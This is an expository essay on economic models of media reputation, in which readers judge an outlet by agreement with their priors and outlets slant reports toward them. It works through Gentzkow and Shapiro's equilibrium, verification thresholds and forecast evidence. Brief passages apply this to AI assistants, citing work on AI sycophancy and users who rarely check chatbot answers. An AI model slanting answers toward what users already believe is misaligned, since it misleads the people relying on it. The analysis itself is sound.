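# Media reputation models in which readers judge accuracy by agreement with their beliefs, and what they imply for AI assistants

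## How a reader judges a source she cannot check

A media reputation model is an economic model of the news in which readers cannot observe an outlet's quality and have to infer it from what the outlet prints. The best-known one comes from *Media Bias and Reputation*, which the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro circulated as a working paper in 2005 and published in a journal in 2006. The paper illustrates the model's starting point with cold fusion, the nuclear fusion that two chemists once thought they had produced at room temperature. Suppose a newspaper reports that scientists have done it. A reader who already thought this very unlikely will doubt the claim and also think less of the newspaper, because it probably had poor information or judged its evidence badly.

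When a report has not been shown to be true or false, and may never be, a reader's own beliefs are most of what she has to judge the outlet by. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, a plain-language account of the research, illustrates this with a report that Elvis has turned up in Central Park, and then with a less absurd case. A reader who is sure that American troops in Iraq went to great lengths to spare civilians will distrust an outlet whose coverage implies deliberate attacks on them, whether or not she is right about the troops.

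### The terms

The *state* is the fact a report is about. In the 2006 model it takes one of two values. For example, a tax cut either raised employment or did not. The reader's *prior* is the probability she gives to a claim before she sees the report. Her prior on whichever state she thinks more likely is θ, which is therefore at least one half. The source's *signal* is the evidence it privately receives about the state.

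Sources come in two types. A *high-quality source* always knows the state and reports it truthfully. A *normal source* sees a noisy signal of the state, which is correct with probability p, and may report whatever it chooses. Only the source knows its type. Its *reputation* is the probability the reader assigns to its being high-quality, and λ is its reputation before she reads the report.

A source *slants* when it reports toward its audience's prior and against its own signal. For example, a newspaper slants if it has good evidence that a tax cut failed but tells readers who expect it to have worked that it did. *Verification*, which Gentzkow and Shapiro call feedback, happens when the reader learns the true state after the report. Its probability is μ. To isolate the reader's side of the problem, we assume for now that normal sources report their signals honestly and that μ is zero.

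### A worked example

Suppose the reader thinks there is a 75% chance that the tax cut worked (θ = 0.75). A normal source is right 80% of the time (p = 0.8), and she gives this source a 30% chance of being high-quality (λ = 0.3).

The source's type matters to her because it determines how much she gains by following it. With no news, she would bet that the tax cut had worked and be right 75% of the time. Following an honest normal source would raise that to 80%, and following a high-quality source would raise it to 100%.

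Suppose 1,000 stories of this kind each come from a different source, with 300 high-quality sources and 700 normal ones. High-quality sources report the truth, so they name her favoured state 75% of the time, giving 225 reports that agree with her and 75 that disagree. A normal source agrees with her when the favoured state is true and its signal is right (0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60), or when the favoured state is false and its signal is wrong (0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05). Normal sources therefore agree with her 65% of the time, giving 455 reports that agree and 245 that disagree.

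She opens one of the 680 reports that agree with her beliefs. About 33% of these (225) come from high-quality sources. If she had opened one of the 320 reports that disagree, the share would have been about 23% (75). So agreement raises the source's reputation from 0.30 to 0.33, and disagreement lowers it to 0.23.

Bayes' rule is the general form of this count. Take how probable an explanation was beforehand, multiply by how probable the evidence would be if the explanation were true, and divide by how probable the evidence was overall, counting every explanation. For a report that agrees with the reader:

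P(high-quality | report agrees) = λθ / (λθ + (1 − λ)[θp + (1 − θ)(1 − p)]) = 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.455) ≈ 0.33

For a report that disagrees, swap θ and 1 − θ throughout.

The fall in reputation is larger than the rise but happens less often, and the average reputation across the 1,000 stories stays at exactly 0.30. The average must stay the same because a reader who expected her opinion of a source to improve on reading it should already have raised that opinion.

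She learns little about a source from one report, but she can learn a good deal from many. Suppose she follows one source through 100 separate stories, each with θ = 0.75. If it agrees with her in 75 of them, its reputation rises to about 0.81. If it agrees in 65, its reputation falls to about 0.03. In principle, she can tell excellent sources from mediocre ones without checking a fact, provided that the mediocre ones stay honest and her 75% is sound. Honesty is the less secure of these conditions, because an outlet that understands how she reasons has a motive to slant its reports.

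### Why this is no error of reasoning

The calculation doesn't assume that the reader enjoys agreement or wants to be proved right, though the result can look like prejudice. The gap between the two types comes entirely from the normal source's mistakes.

A normal source errs in 20% of stories whichever state is true, but the favoured state is true three times as often as the other one. Errors therefore turn agreement into disagreement in 15% of all stories (0.75 × 0.2) and disagreement into agreement in only 5% (0.25 × 0.2). The net effect is that the normal source agrees with the reader in 65% of stories, ten percentage points less than the 75% for a source that never errs. In general, the gap is (1 − p)(2θ − 1), where p is the source's accuracy and θ is the probability of the favoured state. Noisy sources contradict a well-founded prior more often than accurate ones do, so a reader who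 ignored disagreement would be discarding evidence about accuracy.

She still learns from a report that disagrees with her. In the example, there is a 23% chance that such a report comes from a high-quality source and is true, a 44% chance that it comes from a normal source that happened to be right, and a 33% chance that it comes from a normal source that was mistaken. The report is true in the first two cases, so she now gives a 67% probability to the state she had thought only 25% likely. The same report leads her to change her mind about the tax cut and to lower her opinion of the newspaper.

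A reader would be making a mistake if she first cut the source's reputation to 0.23 and then used that lower figure to weigh the same report again. She would be counting the surprise twice, which would leave her at 65% instead of 67%. The difference is small here, but double counting is stubbornness rather than Bayesian caution.

Her change of mind depends on her prior being fairly mild. Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that θ is smaller than p, so even a normal source's signal outweighs the reader's prior. The cold-fusion reader's prior is outside that range. If she has θ = 0.99 against cold fusion and the other numbers stay the same, a report in its favour raises her belief in the claim from 1% to about 6% and lowers the newspaper's reputation from 0.30 to 0.02.

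Philosophers who study testimony have independently reached the same inference. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) describe two models of it, using "the Earth is flat" as the unexpected claim. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one answers as if by coin flip, which makes it a normal source with p = 0.5. The hearer lowers her estimate of the source's reliability after a claim she thought less than 50% likely, and raises it after one she thought more than 50% likely. Olsson and Angere's model also allows for sources that are wrong more often than right, so a hearer can take an assertion as evidence for its opposite. (An honest normal source cannot have that effect, because its p is above one half.) Experiments by Collins and colleagues suggest that people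 do revise their view of a source in this way, but it is harder to tell whether news readers infer accuracy from agreement or just enjoy being agreed with.

This defence depends on the reader's belief being well-founded. Suppose she still gives her favoured state a 75% chance, but in stories of this kind it is true only 25% of the time. High-quality sources then contradict her in 75% of stories and normal ones in 65%, so high-quality sources end up with a slightly lower average reputation, 0.26 against 0.27. She has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but because her prior is bad, she trusts the worse sources slightly more. Two readers with opposite priors will likewise draw opposite conclusions about a newspaper from the same article. One raises its reputation to 0.33 and the other lowers it to 0.23, though both reason correctly.

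### What the inference requires

A report can change the reader's opinion of a source's quality only if she is unsure of that quality and the types differ in accuracy. If λ is 0 or 1, she already knows which type she faces. If p = 1, a normal source makes no mistakes, so she can't tell the types apart by their accuracy.

For her prior to affect the source's reputation, she must also be unable to check the report. If she later learns the true state, a correct report raises the source's reputation from 0.30 to 0.35, and a wrong one lowers it to zero, since a high-quality source is never wrong. Her prior affects neither number, so a surprising report that turns out to be true raises the source's reputation as much as an expected one. Gentzkow and Shapiro name weather, sports results and stock returns as subjects where the truth comes out quickly, and foreign wars, the effects of tax policies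 and the evidence on global warming as subjects where it comes out late or is hard to see.

Finally, her prior has to favour one side. With p = 0.8 and λ = 0.3 as before, the effect grows with θ as follows.

| Prior θ | High-quality source agrees | Normal source agrees | Reputation after agreement | Reputation after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 60% | 56% | 0.31 | 0.28 |
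| 0.75 | 75% | 65% | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 74% | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 79% | 0.35 | 0.02 |

At θ = 0.5, the reader can infer nothing about the source's type from its report, because she has no view for the report to agree with and both types name each state half the time. As θ rises, the reward for agreement barely grows, while the penalty for disagreement becomes severe. By θ = 0.99, the source's reputations after agreement and disagreement are almost the ones that verification would produce, because a nearly certain reader uses her prior as if it were a check on the facts.

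None of this hangs on the particular numbers, or on a source that is never wrong. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in the *Supplemental Appendix to "Media Bias and Reputation"*, prove a more general version, with any set of possible reports. Fix one report that points toward the reader's favoured state. Let h₁ and h₀ be the probabilities that the better source issues it when that state is true and when it is false, and let n₁ and n₀ be the same probabilities for the worse source. The reader's opinion of the source depends on the ratio

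[θh₁ + (1 − θ)h₀] / [θn₁ + (1 − θ)n₀],

and this ratio rises with θ exactly when h₁n₀ is greater than h₀n₁. In the worked example that is 1 × 0.2 against 0 × 0.8. The condition holds whenever the report is stronger evidence coming from the better source than from the worse one, which is close to what "better" means. So if two readers start with the same opinion of a source and see the same report, the one who found it more plausible beforehand ends up trusting the source more.

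The proof requires that the state have only two possible values. Cheng and Reshidi (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* that agreement can be a bad sign when the source gives a numerical estimate. A source with weak evidence keeps its best estimates close to what everyone already expected, so an estimate far from expectations suggests a good source.

Cheng and Reshidi write about AI assistants, whose users face the same problem as the newspaper reader. A company can advertise that its model gets 96% of graduate-level mathematics questions right, but a user can infer little from this about how reliable the model is on her taxes, so she has to judge that partly from the answer itself. She will often do so without checking the answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) watched 12 students use nine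 assistants from 2025, and the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references. The people surveyed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) did not consistently verify chatbot answers either.

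## Why an outlet that wants to look accurate slants its reports

An outlet that knows how its readers reason can gain by printing something other than what its evidence shows. Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that the normal source chooses what to print and cares only about its reputation, then work out how often it will contradict its own evidence.

### The model step by step

A single outlet serves a large number of readers, who all have the same prior θ. Events happen in this order:

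1. Chance determines the state and the outlet's type.
2. The outlet receives its signal.
3. The outlet publishes a report naming one of the two states. Only a normal outlet has any choice about which.
4. Readers, who decided to buy before they could see the report, revise their beliefs about the state and about the outlet. Each then acts on her beliefs and gains if her action fits the state. For example, she might back a second tax cut if she thinks the first one worked.
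5. Verification may follow. In the simplest case μ is zero, so readers never find out the truth.
6. The outlet receives a payoff that rises with its reputation among readers.

Gentzkow and Shapiro don't specify where this payoff comes from, but a second round of the same game would produce it, because a reader will pay more for a report that she thinks is more likely to come from a high-quality source. News executives talk as if reputation were worth money. After CBS News relied on possibly fabricated documents for a 2004 story about President Bush's military service, the network's president wrote that nothing mattered more to the network than its credibility.

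Readers pay before they read the report, so its contents can't affect the day's sales, only what readers think of the outlet afterwards. At that point, it makes no difference to the outlet whether the report helps them choose well.

As before, θ lies between one half and p, so even a normal outlet's report is worth following if it is honest.

A slanted report in the model is a false one, but Gentzkow and Shapiro also mean to cover subtler slant. They compare three accounts of a battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra in 2003. Fox News reported that American forces had killed at least 54 Iraqis while fending off ambushes. The *New York Times* gave the American figure and added that Iraqis disputed it. Al Jazeera's English website reported that commanders admitted having no proof, and that the only corpses at the hospital were civilians'. All three accounts drew on the same facts, but each leaves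 its reader with a different belief about what happened. The model includes that belief but not the wording that produced it.

### Why honesty does not last

Suppose readers expect normal outlets to be honest. In the tax-cut example, a report that agrees with readers' beliefs then raises an outlet's reputation from 0.30 to 0.33, and one that disagrees lowers it to 0.23. A normal outlet with evidence that the tax cut failed would have a better reputation if it reported that the tax cut worked. Every other normal outlet with that evidence would have the same incentive, so readers would be wrong to expect honesty.

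Now suppose readers expect normal outlets always to agree with them. Out of 1,000 stories, all 700 from normal outlets would agree, and so would 225 of the 300 from high-quality outlets. Only the other 75 stories from high-quality outlets would disagree. A report that disagreed with readers would therefore give its outlet a reputation of 1, while one that agreed would give it only 0.24, so normal outlets would all want to disagree.

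In equilibrium, normal outlets must misreport some unwelcome signals and print others. An outlet will do both only if both reports leave it with the same reputation, since otherwise it would always choose the one that was better for its reputation. Economists call this a mixed strategy. It can describe either a single editor who chooses at random or an industry in which some editors suppress unwelcome findings and others print them, in proportions that readers know.

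Agreeing and disagreeing reports leave an outlet with the same reputation only if normal outlets agree with readers as often as high-quality ones do, 75% of the time. Honest normal outlets would agree in only 455 of their 700 stories. To reach 525, they have to agree with readers in 70 of the 245 stories where their signal contradicts readers' beliefs, or about 29% of them.

The general formula comes from the same count. A normal outlet receives a welcome signal with probability θp + (1 − θ)(1 − p) and an unwelcome one with probability θ(1 − p) + (1 − θ)p. If it misreports a fraction σ of the unwelcome signals, its reports agree with the reader as often as the truth does when

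θp + (1 − θ)(1 − p) + σ[θ(1 − p) + (1 − θ)p] = θ.

Solving for σ gives

σ = (2θ − 1)(1 − p) / [θ(1 − p) + (1 − θ)p].

The numerator is the gap in agreement between a source that never errs and an honest normal one, which is 10 percentage points in the example. The denominator is the share of unwelcome signals, 35%. Dividing 10 by 35 gives 0.29.

An outlet could also agree 75% of the time by ignoring its evidence and naming the favoured state in 75% of stories at random. Its reputation would be just as safe, but its reports would be right only 62.5% of the time, and readers would do better to rely on their priors. Gentzkow and Shapiro set such cases aside and study the most informative equilibrium, in which the outlet prints every welcome signal faithfully, because it is the one that survives if there is even a slight chance of verification. Without verification, the outlet's payoff does not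 reward truthful reporting.

### How much slant to expect

Slant grows as the reader's prior gets stronger. In every row of the table, p is 0.8, so a reader who followed an honest normal outlet would be right 80% of the time. Her gain is the difference, in percentage points, between this 80% and how often she would be right by betting on her prior.

| Prior θ | Slant σ | Right when following a slanting normal outlet | Gain over prior, honest outlet | Gain over prior, slanting outlet |
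|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 80.0% | 30 points | 30 points |
| 0.60 | 0.09 | 78.2% | 20 points | 18.2 points |
| 0.65 | 0.15 | 77.8% | 15 points | 12.8 points |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 77.9% | 10 points | 7.9 points |
| 0.75 | 0.29 | 78.6% | 5 points | 3.6 points |
| 0.79 | 0.36 | 79.6% | 1 point | 0.6 points |

Better evidence reduces slant. With θ at 0.75, raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers σ from 0.29 to 0.17, and at p = 0.99 σ is 0.02. Even without slanting, a more accurate outlet agrees with its readers nearly as often as a high-quality one does, so it needs less slant to match that rate. As long as θ is below p, σ is below one half, so a normal outlet prints most of its unwelcome evidence.

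Neither the outlet's starting reputation λ nor the editor's own view of the tax cut appears in the formula. Two reports leave the outlet with the same reputation when both types agree equally often, whether high-quality outlets are common or rare. An editor who privately doubts that the tax cut worked slants toward the readers' belief as much as one who shares that belief.

I would not lean hard on the irrelevance of λ.

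With λ at 0.001, honest reporting would leave an outlet's reputation at about 0.0012 after a report that agrees with readers' beliefs and 0.0007 after one that disagrees. That difference is enough to produce the full 29% slant in the model, because the outlet faces no penalty for lying. An editor with even a mild distaste for lying would report the evidence honestly, because the difference in reputation is so small.

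### What slant buys and what it costs

Slant doesn't improve the outlet's reputation, which is 0.30 before the report and 0.30 afterwards, whichever state the outlet reports. Yet normal outlets can't keep reporting honestly, because if readers expected honesty, a report that contradicted their beliefs would again lower an outlet's reputation.

Good and mediocre sources now both agree with a reader in about 75 stories out of 100, so she cannot tell them apart however long she reads.

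Slanting also makes the reports less informative about the state. In the example, a normal outlet's signal is unwelcome in 35% of all stories, made up of 20% where the signal is right and 15% where it is wrong. By misreporting 29% of these unwelcome signals, the outlet replaces a correct signal with a wrong report in 5.7% of all stories and a wrong signal with a correct report in 4.3%. A reader who follows a normal outlet is therefore right about 78.6% of the time instead of 80%.

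She would have been right 75% of the time with no newspaper, so slant reduces what the outlet's report adds from five percentage points to about 3.6. In general, an honest normal outlet adds p − θ to her chance of being right, and a slanting one adds (1 − σ)(p − θ), so slant removes a fraction σ of the report's value. If she doesn't know which type of outlet she is reading, and 30% of outlets are high-quality, the loss is smaller, and she is right 85% of the time instead of 86%.

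Slant makes only the reports that agree with her less reliable. They are true 95% of the time under honest reporting and 90% under slant. Reports that contradict her become slightly more reliable, true 70% of the time instead of 67%, because normal outlets print fewer of them, so a larger share comes from high-quality outlets. She knows σ, so she can adjust how much she trusts each kind of report, but she can't tell which of the reports that agree with her are false.

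Gentzkow and Shapiro also show that slant can hurt the outlet. Their Proposition 2 compares the equilibrium with a case where the outlet must report its signal truthfully. If λ is small enough, and slant does not disappear as λ shrinks, forced honesty would leave readers at least as well off and make the outlet strictly better off.

The outlet gains because readers will pay more for a more informative report. But honest reports would also let readers learn about quality, which is bad for normal outlets. In the example, a normal outlet's average reputation after a story would fall from 0.300 to 0.297, and a high-quality outlet's would rise to 0.307. When λ is close to zero, no report can move reputation far from zero, so these effects are negligible and the gain in sales outweighs them. When λ is larger, a normal outlet may prefer that readers not learn about quality. The result is somewhat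 awkward because it requires small values of λ, at which a slight distaste for lying would be enough to stop the slant.

An outlet in this position would like to promise honesty and be believed, but it has no reason to keep the promise once readers have paid. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) explicitly makes it a condition of the reputation model that outlets cannot commit to a reporting policy. In the survey's baseline case, outlets commit to a policy in advance, readers want only information, and no slant occurs. If outlets could commit in the reputation model, their announced policies would reveal their types.

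In the same survey, Gentzkow and colleagues separate distortion, where an outlet misstates or needlessly withholds what it knows, from filtering, where it has to choose among facts or summarise them. No reader can be better off with a distorted report than with a truthful one, but filtered reports can't be ranked this way because different readers need different facts. Gentzkow and colleagues believe that filtering accounts for much of media bias in practice, and they find it in the Samarra stories that motivate the 2006 model. The model's welfare result need not apply to that filtering.

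### Managers who do what shareholders expect

The idea that people act on their audience's beliefs against their own evidence is older than its application to newspapers. Brandenburger and Polak (1996), in *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors*, studied company managers who care about the current share price. Such managers may do what investors believe the firm should do, even when the managers have better information. This can happen no matter how many informed firms face a similar decision.

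Brandenburger and Polak compare managers who aim for a high share price with managers who herd, copying one another's choices to maximise profit. Both groups waste information, but those who aim for a high share price waste strictly more. Gentzkow and Shapiro also credit Canice Prendergast's 1993 work on workers who skew their reports to match what their manager has already found.

A manager wants the market to think that the decision was a good one, whereas an outlet in the 2006 media model wants readers to think that it knows the truth. A source that knows the truth sometimes contradicts its readers, so normal outlets in the model must sometimes do so too if they want to pass for one.

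### How far the result depends on its assumptions

Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that high-quality sources are honest. In the slanted equilibrium, these sources lose nothing by being honest, because either report leaves them with the same reputation. If both high-quality and low-quality sources could choose what to print, there would generally be other equilibria, but Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that only the one they describe passes a reasonable test of stability.

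Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, derive the better source's honesty instead of assuming it. In their model, which they apply to news media and to raters who compare two chatbots' answers, a judge hears an expert who knows the true answer and a quack who knows nothing. She has to pick one of them, and her rough knowledge lets her rule out some claims. If she tossed a coin whenever both claims were plausible, the quack would stick to moderate claims, which she is least likely to rule out. If she instead favors the more extreme of two plausible claims by the right amount, no claim is safer for the quack than any other. The quack then makes each claim as often as it is true, and the expert does best by telling the truth. Favoring extreme claims in this way doesn't make the judge less likely to pick the expert, because she does it only when she thinks the two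 speakers are equally likely to be the expert.

Hörner and Onuchic's result depends on rewarding a speaker only for being chosen, which lets the judge treat two equally credible speakers differently. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, the outlet's reward depends directly on readers' beliefs, so equal reputations must bring equal rewards. Hörner and Onuchic show that pandering returns if the speaker's reward depends on the judge's belief alone. Their result weakens the 2006 result less than it might seem to, because the speaker who turns out to be honest is the expert, whom Gentzkow and Shapiro already assumed to be honest, and the quack has no evidence to suppress. When true answers cluster tightly around the middle, the quack may again drop extreme claims and favour moderate ones.

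The limit on θ matters more. Suppose the reader and the outlet both give the favoured state a 90% chance and p is still 0.8. The outlet's best guess is then the favoured state, whatever its signal. If it always printed its best guess, it would never disagree with the reader, while a high-quality source would disagree in 10% of stories. To pass for a high-quality source, the outlet must sometimes print evidence against the favoured state, even though it still thinks that state is more likely. Gentzkow and Shapiro note this reversal and add that reports would still follow readers' priors overall.

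In related models, experts who care about their reputation for forecasting may convey no information when the prior is concentrated enough, according to the survey *Learning from Experts* (2008). The survey also credits Ottaviani and Sørensen with showing that experts in such a model send at most two distinct messages, even in the most informative equilibrium. A model with only two possible reports may therefore leave out less than it appears to, although sources that give numerical estimates can face different incentives.

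The 2006 model also treats the quality of the outlet's evidence, p, as fixed. If a normal outlet could secretly pay to raise p, it would have no reason to when μ is zero, because its reputation stays at λ whatever it prints. Real outlets do pay for better evidence. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite the NBC News president's estimate that covering the war in Afghanistan would cost each network about $1 million a week, a tenth of its weekly spending. They take such figures as a sign that viewers care about facts. But the spending pays off only if viewers can see the effort or sometimes find out who was right.

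Readers in the model know how often normal outlets slant, and this keeps σ down to 0.29. If they believed instead that every outlet was honest, agreeing with them would always improve an outlet's reputation. A normal outlet would then misreport every unwelcome signal, and its reports would carry no information. Its reputation with a trusting reader would still rise, from 0.30 to 0.88 after 20 agreeable reports in a row, although an unbroken run of agreement ought to make her suspicious.

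In Gentzkow and Shapiro's (2006) basic model, readers are equally likely to learn the truth whatever the outlet prints. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2020), in *Reputation and news suppression in the media industry*, assume instead that publishing a scandal draws attention to it and makes the truth more likely to come out. An outlet may then withhold a scandal even when readers think a scandal is as likely as not, a case in which Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts no slant. Outlets that start with a better reputation have a stronger reason to stay silent. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez give the example of *Newsweek*, which held back the story of President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky in 1998. Its editor later explained that an error could have been a mortal blow to the magazine's reputation. The Drudge Report, a far less influential website, published the story instead.

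## What changes when readers may learn the truth

Suppose a careful study of employment comes out a year after the tax-cut story and settles what the tax cut did. Readers can then compare the newspaper's report with the truth. A newspaper that expects such a study still gains by agreeing with its readers if nobody checks its report, but it has to weigh that gain against what it loses if somebody does.

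### The threshold for honesty

Suppose a normal outlet receives a signal that the tax cut failed, and its readers expect honest reporting. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the outlet's payoff equal its reputation.

If nobody checks, the outlet has a reputation of 0.331 after reporting that the tax cut worked and 0.234 after reporting that it failed. The outlet therefore gains G = 0.097 in reputation by agreeing with readers.

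If readers learn the truth, a correct report raises the outlet's reputation to 0.349, whichever state it named, and a wrong one reduces it to zero. After seeing the unwelcome signal, the outlet still assigns probability q to the readers' favoured state. Its expected reputation is therefore 0.349q if it agrees with readers and 0.349(1 − q) if it disagrees, so its expected loss from agreeing is L = 0.349(1 − 2q).

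Readers learn the truth with probability μ, so the outlet's overall gain from slanting is

(1 − μ)G − μL.

This falls as μ rises, and it reaches zero at

μ* = G / (G + L).

Above the threshold μ*, the outlet does better by printing its unwelcome evidence, and honesty is the only equilibrium (Gentzkow and Shapiro 2006, Proposition 1). Slant is ruled out because readers who expected some slant would think better of an outlet that disagreed with them, so agreeing would benefit the outlet even less than it does when they expect honesty.

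The outlet's own view of the tax cut had no effect on slant when nobody could check, but it matters a good deal when readers may learn the truth. If the outlet's prior is 0.5, q is 0.2, the chance that its signal is wrong, which makes L 0.209 and μ* about 0.32. If the outlet shares its readers' prior of 0.75, the unwelcome signal lowers its belief in the favoured state only to 0.43. It therefore expects a check to confirm the agreeable report 43% of the time, and L falls to 0.050. μ* rises to about 0.66, so an outlet that shares its readers' beliefs needs roughly twice as much checking to keep it honest.

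The threshold also rises with the strength of the shared prior, from 0.18 when θ is 0.6 to 0.92 when θ is 0.79. Once θ exceeds p, which is 0.8 here, the outlet thinks its readers are probably right even after an unwelcome signal, so the prospect of a check gives it no reason to contradict them.

Below μ*, outlets still slant, but less. The chance of a check makes disagreeing with readers more attractive to an outlet with unwelcome evidence. The outlet stays indifferent between its two reports only if agreeing earns it a better reputation than disagreeing when nobody checks, which requires normal outlets to slant less often. In the running example, the share of unwelcome signals that normal outlets misreport falls as follows.

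| Chance of verification μ | Slant σ, outlet's prior 0.5 | Slant σ, outlet's prior 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

Verification can therefore remove most of the slant even when it is unlikely, provided that it would come while the outlet still cares about the answer and that readers remember who reported what. A historian's verdict thirty years later comes too late to count toward μ.

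The thresholds depend on how the outlet values reputation. If each extra bit of reputation is worth less than the last, ruin matters more relative to possible gains, and honesty is easier to sustain. With a payoff equal to the square root of reputation, the two thresholds drop to about 0.20 and 0.52.

The calculation assumes that μ is fixed and the same for every report. In practice, rival outlets do some of the checking, and a surprising report may attract more checking than an expected one.

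### Evidence from subjects where the truth comes out

If the model is right, outlets should show little slant on subjects where readers soon learn the truth. In 2006, Gentzkow and Shapiro offered weather forecasts, football predictions and analysts' forecasts of company earnings as evidence for this.

Weather forecasters have a reputation for good calibration, which means that it rains after about 30% of their "30%" forecasts, and likewise for other numbers. But calibration alone doesn't rule out slant. A forecaster who ignored all her evidence and quoted the average frequency of rain every day would be perfectly calibrated, and if her readers' prior was that same average, she would never contradict them. Readers can rule this out only if her forecasts are also more accurate than quoting the average would be.

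The US National Weather Service's forecasters were clearly using their evidence, because their forecasts were more accurate than predicting the average frequency of rain every day. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) checked almost 13 million rain forecasts against records from 734 weather stations. The squared error of the agency's day-ahead forecasts was 47% lower than that of the average frequency in the cooler half of the year, and 36% lower in the warmer half.

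The agency's forecasts were less well calibrated than their reputation suggests. In the warmer months, its three-day-ahead forecasts gave an average 16% chance of rain, but rain fell 22% of the time. They underestimated rain, which fits what most readers would assume, since most days are dry. Part of the error arose because the agency leaves forecasts of 0% and most forecasts of 10% blank on its website, and Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as zero.

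A government agency is a poor test of a model about outlets that sell news. It has no subscriptions to lose, so it might be honest even if readers could never check its forecasts. Early research on calibration has the same weakness, because a well-known 1977 study by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler used the agency's forecasts.

Commercial forecasters are a better test, and their record is worse. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) covers about 169,000 forecasts for 42 American locations over 14 months. When the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain later the same day, rain fell only 5.5% of the time. Forecasts between 40% and 90% were close to the actual frequency of rain.

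This is not slant in the model's sense. It rained in only about a fifth of the forecast periods, so an outlet leaning toward its readers' prior would have predicted too little rain, whereas the channel predicted too much. Bickel and Kim point to the channel's software, rather than to viewers minding a soaking more than a needless umbrella. Forecasters chose only a description, such as "isolated thunder", and a program adjusted the percentages to fit. The program apparently treated every chance of rain below about 30% as much the same kind of dry day.

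The Weather Channel's forecasts show that easy checking doesn't guarantee accuracy. Anyone could have caught the error by looking outside, yet it lasted for the whole 14 months. In the larger set of forecasts from 2008 to 2010, the channel's day-ahead excess had fallen from 6.4 percentage points to 0.6 in the warmer months but risen from 1.4 points to 3.2 in the cooler months. The two studies used different stations, so it is hard to tell whether scrutiny improved the forecasts.

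Gentzkow and Shapiro compared the *New York Times*'s football predictions for 1994–2000 with the betting line, the margin of victory that bookmakers set for each game. A newspaper that slanted toward local fans would pick New York's teams to beat the line too often, but they found no sign that the *Times* did this. The test works well because the line is a neutral forecast and each game's result shows within days whether the prediction was right.

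It has limits, though. The two New York teams played a combined total of at most 224 regular-season games in seven seasons, and a sample that small could easily hide a bias of five percentage points. If many fans bet on their own team, the betting line may overrate the team, in which case a paper that matched the line would overrate it too. The predictions also don't show whether the rest of the sports section is biased, since it can include opinions that a game's score can't refute, such as a columnist's claim that the coach is a genius.

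Readers of analysts' earnings forecasts also learn the truth quickly, when the company publishes its results. But unlike most newspaper readers, analysts' clients are often professional investors with the resources to track who was right. Analysts also have well-known reasons for optimism unrelated to their clients' priors, such as staying on good terms with the company's managers or winning business for their own bank. An accurate forecast may therefore reflect demanding clients, and an optimistic one may reflect the bank's interests, so neither is much evidence about whether verification stops outlets from agreeing with their audience.

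A later study goes against the prediction. Raymond and Taylor (2021), in *Tell all the truth, but tell it slant*, compared the *New York Times*'s weather reports from the late nineteenth century with the schedule of the Giants, then the local baseball team. The newspaper's own forecasts predicted fair weather 14.2 percentage points more often when there was a home game. Readers could check these forecasts against that afternoon's weather, so μ was about as high as it ever gets, and the model doesn't allow for that much slant when μ is so high.

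However, the baseball schedule does not make sunshine more likely, so although it changed what fans hoped for, it should not have changed what a sensible reader expected. Raymond and Taylor conclude that the bias is consistent with a motive to give readers what they wanted. If so, readers may have enjoyed good news for its own sake, and verification discourages an outlet much less from supplying good news than from faking accuracy.

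I don't think any of these cases tests Proposition 1 directly. They compare weather and football with politics, and those subjects differ in much more than how soon the truth comes out. For example, people care less about being right about the weather, and it is rarely a partisan issue. A proper test would keep the outlet and subject the same and change only the chance that readers learn the truth.

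### When only published stories get checked

Outlets in the 2006 model cannot avoid verification, though a normal outlet would prefer to. In the running example, an honest normal outlet is right 80% of the time, so if a check is certain, its average reputation falls from 0.30 to 0.8 × 0.349, or 0.279. The normal type loses on average because checks help readers tell the types apart.

In Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez's model of withheld scandals, an outlet can avoid being checked against the truth by printing routine news instead of a scandal. Readers then never learn the truth, or learn it too late to affect the outlet's reputation. If the outlet prints a scandal, readers learn the truth with probability μ, perhaps through an inquiry or a trial. In the basic version, the probability of a scandal is one half.

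Suppose that p is 0.8 and λ is 0.3, as in the running example, and that readers expect honesty and the outlet has evidence of a scandal. Silence leaves its reputation at 0.30. Printing the scandal also leaves it at 0.30 if nobody checks, but lowers it to 0.279 on average if somebody does. Silence is therefore better for the outlet whenever μ is above zero, and its advantage grows with μ. As outlets withhold more scandals, readers start to see a printed one as a sign of quality. This continues until printing is as good for the outlet's reputation as silence, or until the outlet has stopped printing scandals altogether.

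More verification leads to more suppression, whereas in the 2006 model it reduces slant and can only help readers. The amount of suppression depends heavily on the outlet's reputation.

| Chance of verification after printing μ | Scandals withheld, reputation 0.3 | Scandals withheld, reputation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 23% |
| 1 | 5% | 50% |

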